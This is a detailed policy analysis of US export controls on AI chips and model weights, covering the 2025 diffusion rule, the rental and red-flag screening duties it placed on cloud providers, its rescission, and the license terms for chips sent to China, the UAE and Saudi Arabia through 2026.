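The rental promise was narrow. A Norwegian operator could rent chips to a Brazilian company for running a finished model, or for training a model below 10²⁶ operations, without breaking it. In its preamble, BIS described the promise more broadly, as a ban on renting out access "sufficient to train" a controlled model. Under that wording, compliance would depend on how much computing power the customer rented, which an operator can easily measure. The certificate itself covers access "for training" a controlled model, so compliance depends on what the customer does with the chips. An operator that rented 20,000 H100s to a Brazilian company for a year would have broken the promise as the preamble describes it, but under the certificate's wording only if the company trained a controlled model.

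Keeping the promise required some customer screening. The operator had to find out where a customer was located and where its ultimate parent was headquartered. For outsiders, it also had to know roughly how large their training runs would be. But BIS didn't ask for a customer list, a log or a later report, so it would have known only who owned the Norwegian chips and what the owner had promised.

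VEUs faced a stricter limit. Without BIS's authorization, they could not train a controlled model, "in whole or in part", for a customer headquartered outside the allied group. They also could not train one at any site outside the group. BIS allowed fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, using up to 25 percent of the operations used to train the original.

The restriction on sites did not depend on the customer's nationality. If it covered training by tenants, a VEU in Malaysia would have needed BIS's permission to let even an American developer train a controlled model there. The wording leaves some doubt, since "may not" applies to the VEU, and an operator could argue that its tenant does the training. But BIS probably meant to cover tenants too, because the same sentence treats renting out chips as a way of training a model, and the limit would have been nearly useless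 if any tenant could ignore it.

### Export controls on model weights

The rule added an entry to the US control list, export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A model is closed if its developer has not published the weights. BIS required a license to send such weights to any country and would normally refuse one for a user headquartered outside the allied group. Allied companies could exchange weights under License Exception AIA and keep them in most other countries, provided that the storage site met the January 2026 security standards.

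BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because models trained with fewer were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. It acknowledged that the number of operations is only a stand-in for what a model can do and said it would consider better measures.

The count included the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning. BIS gave a formula for a simple model:

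operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training examples

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train a model on one example. Processing the example takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations for each. A language model with one trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, uses about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough to fall under the control.

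The formula is simple, but several exclusions and additions made the real calculation harder:

- **Open models.** BIS did not control published weights. A company could also train an open model further without making it controlled, up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ extra operations or 25 percent of the training total, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.)
- **The moving threshold.** BIS excluded closed models that took fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. Each time somebody published a stronger open model, the threshold could rise above 10²⁶.
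- **Data from other models.** If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data that another model had generated, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating the data. If the other model was closed, it also had to add the operations spent on training that model.

The last of these could bring a fairly modest training run under the control. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations on rented chips, and a fifth of that training relies on private data from its own earlier closed model, which took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the new weights are controlled. The company renting out the chips would have seen less than half of the operations that counted toward the total.

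BIS used an unusual version of its foreign direct product rule to extend the control to models trained abroad. The rule normally covers goods from a factory that contains US technology. BIS treated the data center as the factory and the weights as its product, so any controlled model trained on US-controlled chips was subject to the EAR wherever the training took place. A developer in Paris that trained such a model with its own staff and data would still have needed US permission to send the weights to India.

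### When renting out chips raised a red flag

These controls left a gap inside the United States. An American cloud provider buying chips for a data center in Virginia needs no export license, so it would not have signed a certificate. It could train a controlled model for the American subsidiary of an Indian company and hand over the weights without sending anything abroad. The subsidiary could then quickly send the weights to its parent.

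BIS responded with a new entry, number 28, on its list of red flags. A provider would have had to work through four questions:

1. Is it supplying computing power to help a customer train a model? Renting out chips to run a finished model did not count.
2. Will the resulting weights fall under ECCN 4E091?
3. Is the customer, or its ultimate parent, headquartered outside the allied group?
4. If all three answers are yes, does the customer intend to export the model?

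BIS considered that the first three facts together created "a substantial risk" of an unlicensed export, for which the provider could be liable as an accomplice. The provider therefore had to ask the fourth question. If the customer planned to export the weights, the provider had to apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to get one first.

The article in the National Law Review calls this red flag a presumption that the service would lead to an illegal export, and argues that it effectively restricted what cloud companies could do for Chinese customers. That fairly describes the likely effect, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not ban such rentals in the red flag. A provider could go ahead if it asked the question and received a credible answer, but it could not avoid asking. BIS states in its guidance on AI training that exporters "may not self-blind to avoid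 license requirements".

BIS was less clear about which providers it meant. In the preamble, it described the red flag as help for American cloud companies located in the United States whose customers are US subsidiaries of foreign firms, and Mayer Brown reads it that way. But the red flag is addressed to anyone providing computing services for such a training run, and it covers any customer from outside the allied group, with or without a US subsidiary. Since models trained abroad on US-controlled chips were also subject to the EAR, a Norwegian operator could not safely have assumed that the red flag did not apply to it.

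This would have made little difference for most new chips in Norway, because the owner had already promised not to rent them out for such training without permission. It would have mattered for older chips, because a Norwegian company that bought 20,000 H100s in 2024 needed no license and signed no certificate. Unless that company became a VEU, the red flag would have been the only part of the rule directing it to ask about an outsider's training run.

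The second question was the hardest to answer. A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the number of operations. If that limit is well below 10²⁶, the provider might reasonably not investigate further. But it cannot tell from its own machines whether the customer is starting from an open model, using data from another model or finishing a run that began elsewhere. It would have had to ask the customer, and BIS did not say what evidence a provider should collect or how far it could trust the answer.

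### How close this came to screening training runs

BIS had now defined a large training run, explained how to count its operations and made some providers ask about it. All of these would be useful in a reporting system, but the rule did not require providers to report the runs. A year earlier, the Department of Commerce (2024) had proposed that American cloud providers tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model. Under red flag 28, a provider only had to ask the customer. If the customer credibly answered that it would keep the weights in the United States, the provider could accept that, and BIS would never have heard about the run.

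Elsewhere in the same rule, BIS revised the procedure by which exporters notify it of certain less powerful chips bound for China and other D:5 countries. Exporters had to state the total TPP of the cluster that the chips would join, and whether outside parties would use it "such as through cloud services". BIS asked allied buyers for nothing comparable, although their clusters could be far larger.

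The other limitation is that BIS was looking for foreigners. The United States was itself a member of the allied group, so a US developer passed nearly every test in the rule by virtue of its headquarters. Here is how the main provisions would have treated a training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, if the developer rented the chips:

| Location of the chips | US developer | Brazilian developer |
|---|---|---|
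| United States, provider not a VEU | No questions | Provider had to ask about exporting the weights |
| Norway, chips received under License Exception AIA | No questions | Owner needed BIS's permission |
| Malaysia, chips received under an individual license | Only what the license required | Provider had to ask about exporting the weights |
| Malaysia, national VEU | Operator probably needed BIS's permission and had to list the customer | Operator needed BIS's permission and had to list the customer |

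Under the rule, one of the largest training runs in the world could have taken place in Norway without anyone telling BIS. A developer in San Francisco might have rented 20,000 H100s from a Norwegian operator for 120 days. At full speed the chips could have performed about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold, and even at 50 percent of that speed the run would have just passed it. The chips have a combined TPP of about 317 million, so BIS would have had the owner's certificate on file. But because the developer and its parent were American, the operator would have broken no promise, seen no red flag and had nobody to notify. The weights would have been subject to the EAR, but the developer could have brought them to the United States without a license.

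Corporate structure could change the result. If the developer signed the Norwegian contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, the customer would be "located" outside the allied group, and the operator would need BIS's permission for the same run. If a Saudi company bought the developer, its ultimate parent would be outside the group, and the operator would need permission even for a contract signed in San Francisco. An operator would therefore have had to check who owned its American customers, but once it had confirmed that they were American, it had no reason under the rule to ask what they were training.

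The exception was the VEU in Malaysia. Before renting to the San Francisco developer, it would have had to find out whether the run would reach 10²⁶ operations and, on the more likely reading, ask BIS for permission if so. BIS would have learned of the run from the application before it started, which would not have been possible with a twice-yearly report. VEUs also had to notify BIS if they failed to meet any requirement, so an operator that discovered an unauthorized run would have had to report it.

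This came from a ban, however, and a developer could avoid it by going elsewhere. It could rent in Norway, where nobody would ask, or divide its work so that no model trained in Malaysia reached the threshold. The 8,000 H100s in Riyadh could have performed at most 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so the operator could have rented them out without asking BIS unless the developer had done part of the training elsewhere or used enough data from another closed model.

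## The rescission of May 2025 and what stayed in force

BIS abandoned the AI diffusion rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to repeal it formally and issue a replacement.

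According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), several news outlets had predicted the announcement, and it came in the week of President Trump's trip to the Middle East, where American executives were looking for AI deals.

In practice, most foreign operators no longer needed a license. A Norwegian or Malaysian company could again buy any number of H100s without one, so BIS had no license to which it could attach a reporting duty. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed licenses under older rules.

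### Objections to the rule

A month earlier, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 percent of US chip industry revenue, had asked BIS to rethink the rule. It complained that the Biden administration had written the rule without formally consulting the industry, and much of its criticism concerned the quotas for countries in the middle group.

The association pointed out that giving every country the same quota, about 50,000 H100s, treated India like Luxembourg. The quota worked out to roughly one chip for every 14 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India. It also expected companies to apply early and ask for more chips than they needed, partly to block competitors, and warned that one large cloud company could use up a country's whole quota.

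That last warning was somewhat overstated, because chips belonging to validated end users (VEUs) did not count toward the quotas, and the largest American cloud companies could have applied for universal VEU status. But the association also objected to universal status, arguing that it would concentrate the market in a few large cloud providers. A smaller provider without that status would have had to compete for the remaining quota.

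Some objections were more technical. BIS had not allowed for replacing failed chips one for one, so an operator could use up quota without gaining any computing power. The association also gave a hypothetical example in which chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million TPP counted as 2.7 million as they passed through factories in several countries.

The governments objected mainly to the ranking. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from US "partners and allies" as well as from industry. The association wrote that BIS had "inexplicably" put more than twenty NATO allies, such as Poland and Czechia, in the middle group. The correct number is 19 of NATO's 32 members. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the allied group.

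The association predicted that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers, citing Alibaba's overseas expansion and a Huawei data center in Egypt. These examples show that Chinese companies were competing for the business, but not that quotas would have driven many buyers to them.

### What the rule's defenders answered

The Biden administration had called the controls "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", according to the research company Kharon. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to buyers that accepted security measures. On this view, buyers in the middle group of countries had to do more to earn trust, and BIS had given them a way to do so through the VEU program. WilmerHale notes that some industry leaders praised the limits on the spread of the technology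 to US adversaries.

BIS had also defended the rule as narrow, writing that it would "address only the starkest risks" at the frontier of AI. The association called this simply incorrect. BIS's claim had some basis, since a buyer could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. However, this exception did not cover sales through distributors, so even a modest order through a distributor could have needed a license.

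In November 2026 BIS introduced license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries, citing the risk of diversion. It had evidently concluded that leaving those destinations unlicensed was a mistake. This supports the defenders on an important point, but it does not justify giving India and Luxembourg the same quota.

The association also wrote that a manufacturer supplying a data center must understand the center's intended use, networking and power consumption, and so typically knows who the end user is, even when a distributor makes the sale. But it added that people can also use AI computing power without physical access to the chips, and that chip companies cannot control this. A seller may therefore know a great deal about a foreign data center's operator but almost nothing about the operator's customers.

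### A rule on the books that nobody enforced

BIS could use a press release to stop its officials from enforcing the rule, but not to repeal it. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. BIS added to the confusion by saying in one version of the press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one.

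In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they can take effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that BIS did not have to submit the planned repeal, because it was not yet a final action. It also concluded that BIS should have submitted the decision not to enforce, because that decision was final and applied to everyone.

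The Department of Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited a decision in which GAO found that a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally was not a rule that Congress must review. GAO replied that the Justice Department policy had left the underlying immigration duties unchanged, whereas BIS had suspended all the duties in the diffusion rule. GAO found a closer parallel in a case about credit unions, whose regulator had used a press statement to end a duty to report income from overdraft fees. GAO had decided in that case that withdrawing a reporting duty changes the obligations of the companies it covers. By the same reasoning, BIS probably could not use a press release to end a duty to report training runs without first notifying Congress.

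GAO concluded that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect". Law firms disagreed about how much this mattered. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. Baker McKenzie regarded the problem as procedural and saw no change for companies following the older rules. A prosecution seems unlikely, since a company could point out that BIS had publicly said it would not enforce the rule, but a cautious lawyer could not rule one out.

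Foreign operators could themselves be liable under General Prohibition 10 of the EAR for running chips that someone else had shipped illegally. The provision bars people from using, storing, financing or servicing an item when they know that its export broke the rules.

### Warnings about chips used to train AI models

On the day it abandoned the diffusion rule, BIS published three guidance documents about advanced chips. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that access to these chips for AI training could help China and other D:5 countries with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. It said the statement updated its earlier advisory opinions, which had left cloud providers with little need to worry about such uses.

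Under the policy statement, a seller might need a license to supply chips to a cloud operator that would use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. An operator might also need a license to transfer chips it already had to a new user or a new use for such training. US persons, such as an American engineer working for a data center in Malaysia, might need a license for any support or contract that could assist the training, even if no chips changed hands.

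However, a license was required only if the person knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer did not meet that condition. BIS's press release described the statement more broadly, as a warning about "training and inference of Chinese AI models". The license triggers do not mention inference, which means running a finished model.

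BIS also threatened to put foreign parties on the Entity List for training such models, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". A listed operator would need permission to get more US chips, and BIS could refuse it. Crowell & Moring compare this to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on foreigners for dealings that US law does not directly forbid. The threat gave BIS influence over operators that needed no license, but it applied to work for China and the other D:5 countries, not to withholding information about an American customer.

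Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that, in another of the documents, BIS presumed General Prohibition 10 applied to three of Huawei's Ascend chips because their manufacture had probably broken US export controls. Foreign operators therefore could not safely avoid US conditions by switching to Huawei.

### The red flags

The remaining document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), contained eleven red flags for chip sellers. Some described an obviously suspicious buyer, such as one that orders many chips to a residential address or has almost no online presence. Others were so broad that they covered much of the industry during an AI boom. One applied to buyers that had received no advanced chips before October 2022, which would include a new cloud company. Another applied to buyers that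 had received some before then and many more since, which would include an older cloud company that was growing.

Two red flags applied more directly to data centers. One was a data center that could not confirm it had enough power, cooling and space for the chips, since the chips might be going somewhere else. The other was a cloud operator that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China.

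BIS advised sellers to check each buyer's ownership and date of incorporation, obtain a certificate about the end user and end use, and if possible visit the data center or use an independent auditor. It recommended extra scrutiny for sites with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced servers. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,000 of them. At 40 percent of full speed, they would take about 14 months to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the diffusion rule's model controls began. The 10-megawatt threshold therefore included many sites too small for the largest training runs.

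BIS suggested that a cloud operator attest that it was not providing chips for training AI models on behalf of parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. This went further than the license requirement because it covered all such training, military or not. The operator would also promise to obey the EAR and pass the same requirements on to its customers. Another cloud company renting the operator's site would therefore be bound as well, at least by contract.

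### How guidance can give a seller "knowledge"

None of these documents was a regulation, so BIS could not use them to create a new license requirement. But some existing requirements depend on what a seller knows, and under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so guidance can affect what a seller can claim it did not know.

Suppose a server maker received an order for 5,000 H100s in June 2025 from a cloud company in Malaysia that was founded in 2023. Shipping the chips to Malaysia did not in itself require a license. But the buyer had no history of importing such chips and would not say whether its users included Chinese companies. Both facts were on BIS's new list, so the seller had to ask more questions. If it shipped the servers without a satisfactory answer and they were used to train a model for Chinese military intelligence,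 BIS could argue that the seller had been aware of a high probability of this and had therefore needed a license.

WilmerHale slightly overstated the documents' effect when it wrote that they "confer 'knowledge' on the exporter community". Knowledge under the EAR concerns a particular fact, and a seller cannot learn from a general warning what a particular Malaysian buyer will do. But the warning makes it much harder for the seller to claim that it saw nothing odd in the buyer's silence. The law firm Hughes Hubbard expects BIS to bring more cases based on high probability. A senior BIS official had also said that the agency planned larger penalties where red flags were present or the exporter had not checked enough.

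Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the result as additional diligence requirements. Formally, they were suggestions, and BIS wrote that they were not meant to replace the checks a company had already found to work best. Sellers would probably still follow BIS's list, because few would want to explain to the agency why they had ignored it.

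This put pressure on foreign operators even without a license condition. A seller worried about liability could refuse to ship until the operator had answered its questions. But the questions were about China and other D:5 countries, and an operator could answer them without identifying its customers. If the Malaysian company's only customer was a developer in San Francisco, the company could truthfully attest that it was not training models for Chinese companies without naming the developer. BIS also did not ask sellers to forward the attestations, so it would normally see them only if it investigated.

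### Buyers with a Chinese parent company

By 2026 many companies were understandably unsure whether an older license requirement still applied. Since November 17, 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in a D:5 country or Macau. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement. Four months later BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule.

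The question mattered because Chinese technology companies had been looking for computing power abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). BIS had already hinted at the answer in a January 2026 rule, which kept a policy of normally denying licenses to such companies outside China (Federal Register, 2026). That policy would have made little sense if they no longer needed licenses.

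BIS answered the question on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), stating that the requirement still applied. The decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had covered only sales to companies without a headquarters or ultimate parent in those places. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement also covered servers and other products containing the chips. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls, although the lawyers Liu cites saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction.

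The older requirement may have become stricter. In its 2023 form, it applied only if the seller had knowledge of the buyer's headquarters or parent. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the version BIS now enforces has no such test, so a seller could be liable for an honest mistake. Baker McKenzie, by contrast, describes the result as effectively a return to the 2023 control. Hogan Lovells' reading fits the guidance better, because BIS cites the 2025 provision as the source of the requirement. BIS was thus still relying on part of a rule it had otherwise stopped enforcing.

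A seller therefore had good reason to investigate who owned each buyer, even in Norway. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* advises companies to identify a buyer's parent and headquarters before shipment and to review past sales. But BIS did not say whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, a question that Baker McKenzie says lawyers had been asking since 2023. If a Malaysian and a Chinese company each own half a data center business, the seller cannot easily tell whether it needs a license.

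The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, because the requirement concerned only the company receiving them.

### Relief for existing data centers

Some operators may already have received chips without the required license. Under General Prohibition 10, they might have had to stop using those chips. BIS avoided this by writing that "bona fide operators" whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR could continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of them "until further notice".

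BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and Baker McKenzie thinks the term could cover several kinds of company in the data center business. The firm advises operators to review their obligations again whenever they take on new customers or add capacity. The relief did not extend to the companies that sold the chips. BIS directed readers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, and Greenberg Traurig thinks this may signal tougher enforcement.

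The operators did not have to register with BIS or submit customer lists to benefit from the relief. BIS could have asked for both in return for letting them keep using the chips, but it left them to decide whether they qualified.

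## Customer screening in individual licenses, 2025 and 2026

After May 2025, BIS had no general scheme it was willing to enforce for foreign data centers, so it set terms one deal at a time. In January 2026 it published criteria for selling fairly advanced chips to China, including one on screening remote customers. The Commerce Department also approved large shipments to Persian Gulf data centers where American AI developers are likely to be tenants, but it published almost nothing about the terms.

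### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. BIS added the new policy to the EAR with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Under this policy, BIS reviews license applications for these exports case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

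The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,830, qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify.

Only exports from the United States get this treatment. BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments sent directly from a Taiwanese factory to China, so the chips have to pass through the United States first. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that an independent laboratory tests them there and the government collects a 25 percent tariff.

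### What the applicant has to show

The applicant is usually the exporter, such as Nvidia. To get a case-by-case review, it has to give BIS:

- the number of these chips it has already shipped to commercial customers in the United States, and the chip's performance figures;
- evidence that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- evidence that exports of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP;
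- confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no restricted party will take part in the deal or use the chips remotely;
- a description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures for keeping those parties out;
- a list of certain intended remote users;
- if the recipient rents out computing power, verification of several promises about the chips and the models trained on them;
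- a description of the recipient's physical security; and
- confirmation that a qualified laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample of each batch. BIS promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by methods it considers appropriate, but did not name any.

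BIS described the screening criterion more strongly in the preamble than in the regulation. In the preamble, the applicant certifies that the recipient "will employ rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures". The regulation only requires the applicant to obtain a description of the procedures and send it to BIS. It does not specify which identity documents a cloud company must collect, how far up the chain of ownership it must look, or how often it must repeat the checks. BIS can refuse a license if the description seems weak, so the criterion may still have some effect, but an applicant cannot know in advance what BIS will accept.

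### Who is bound, and to what

The exporter makes the certifications, even though the Chinese recipient runs the data center. Suppose Nvidia applies to ship H200s to Alibaba, which has a large cloud business. Nvidia asks Alibaba how it screens its customers and who they will be, then passes the answers to BIS. Alibaba's cloud customers make no commitments directly to BIS. If Alibaba's answers are false, BIS can investigate Nvidia in the United States much more easily than Alibaba in China.

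The license can still cover cloud customers' work. When the recipient rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that neither the recipient nor its cloud customers will let restricted parties use the chips or algorithms trained on them. The recipient and its customers also may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees.

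Read literally, the promise about weights would stop Alibaba from publishing any model it trained on these H200s, since anyone could then download it. Alibaba publishes many of its models. BIS may not have intended this, because the EAR generally do not apply to published information, but the new paragraph has no exception for published models. Either way, BIS was using a chip license to control what happens to a model that a cloud customer trains. Requiring only a report of the training would be less intrusive.

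### What BIS learns about remote users

The applicant must list any intended remote user located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. BIS set no minimum size, so for a big Chinese cloud company the list could in principle include a student who briefly rents one chip. The word "intended" gives the applicant some leeway, since a cloud company cannot name next year's customers.

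BIS also set no schedule for updating the list. An exporter would have to report any important change it learned of, but it has no regular way to see who is renting the chips a year after delivery.

The list does not have to show how much computing power each user will rent or what they will use it for, and it would not normally include American developers. If a developer in San Francisco rented 8,000 H200s from Alibaba, Alibaba would have to make sure the developer was not a restricted party, but nobody would have to give BIS the developer's name. BIS could change the wording to cover such developers by adding the United States to the list of countries.

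### What has happened under the rule

BIS approved far more chips than China received. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports had been "minimal". He was counting both mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

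China's own controls were part of the reason. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company was thought to have a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

On November 19, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published license data that BIS normally keeps secret. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS had marked them "Approved, not shipped".

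Nvidia had approval to sell 75,000 chips to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. At 40 percent of full speed, 75,000 H200s could reach the diffusion rule's threshold for a controlled model, 10²⁶ operations, in about 39 days.

Two days before the release, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25. She did not explain the halt, but AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with the published approvals. The Nvidia approvals that EconoTimes lists by company total 272,000 chips, and even if all the approvals it does not break down were for Nvidia, the total would be about 579,000. BIS may have approved more after May, or the estimate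 may be too high.

Reporters also found reasons to doubt how carefully BIS vetted the buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* summarizes a New York Times investigation, which found that two approved companies had empty offices and that receptionists in the buildings had not heard of them. Some of their executives had links to firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

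The committee's complaint that BIS had approved "Chinese Military Companies" such as Alibaba and Tencent is weaker evidence of lax screening. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) confirms that both are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing. But the January rule uses the EAR's own definition of a military end user, and a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting it. The empty offices are more troubling. If BIS approved a buyer without establishing that it had a working office, it is unlikely that anyone seriously examined how the buyer would screen its cloud customers. However, so few chips have reached the mainland that the screening has hardly been tested.

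### The Gulf approvals

In 2025, chip buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses, and both countries wanted very large numbers of chips. In May 2025, Trump visited Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. Work began on a first data center of one gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, would lead the project with American partners.

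Under an agreement that month, the UAE could buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* cites a Bloomberg report that the first licenses under the agreement covered only data centers run by American companies, not those run by G42.

Microsoft has published the most about its licenses. Earlier licenses let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, as GB300s, a much newer Nvidia chip. If Microsoft based these equivalents on speed with 16-bit numbers, all these chips together match about 26,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than four months at 40 percent of full speed.

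On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it had approved chip exports to two foreign operators, G42 and the Saudi state-backed AI company Humain (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company may receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A GB300 performs roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 35,000 of them running at 40 percent of full speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

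### What the governments published about the terms

The Commerce Department made the G42 and Humain approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but published no details. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The wording suggests that BIS and the companies were still working out at least some of the terms when the department announced the approvals.

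"Reporting" to BIS could mean a regular count of the chips, notice of any theft or intrusion, or a list of tenants and what they are doing. The first two would fit the agency's usual concern with diversion, but only the last would give it any information about an American developer. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* discussed publicizing the requirements as part of a clearer roadmap for Gulf exports.

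Microsoft disclosed only slightly more, and none of it concerns what its customers train. It said its licenses had "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions" and called the safeguards behind the September approval "updated and stringent". Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025) quotes a company executive on the work needed to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards.

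The governments' promises to each other are just as general. The Commerce Department linked the UAE campus to a new framework between the two governments, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership", and Humain's approval to a similar Saudi agreement. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the UAE has committed to protect sensitive US technology from diversion. The Jerusalem Post reports that the UAE has also promised to match its own AI build-out with investment in American data centers. The promise against diversion obliges the UAE to keep chips and technology away from forbidden users, but does not oblige Emirati companies to tell BIS about permitted ones.

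### The UAE leaves the license system

A BIS rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, removed the license requirement for the UAE's most important buyers. The UAE government and approved companies have "license-free access to advanced computing items" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that these buyers do not need a license exception either. BIS lists the approved companies in a new supplement to the EAR, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026). Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* names G42 as one of them.

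The administration justified the change by citing the UAE's support in the war against Iran and importance as a trading partner. Previous administrations had resisted it because they feared chips would leak to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* criticizes G42's new access as "near-unfettered" and points to financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner.

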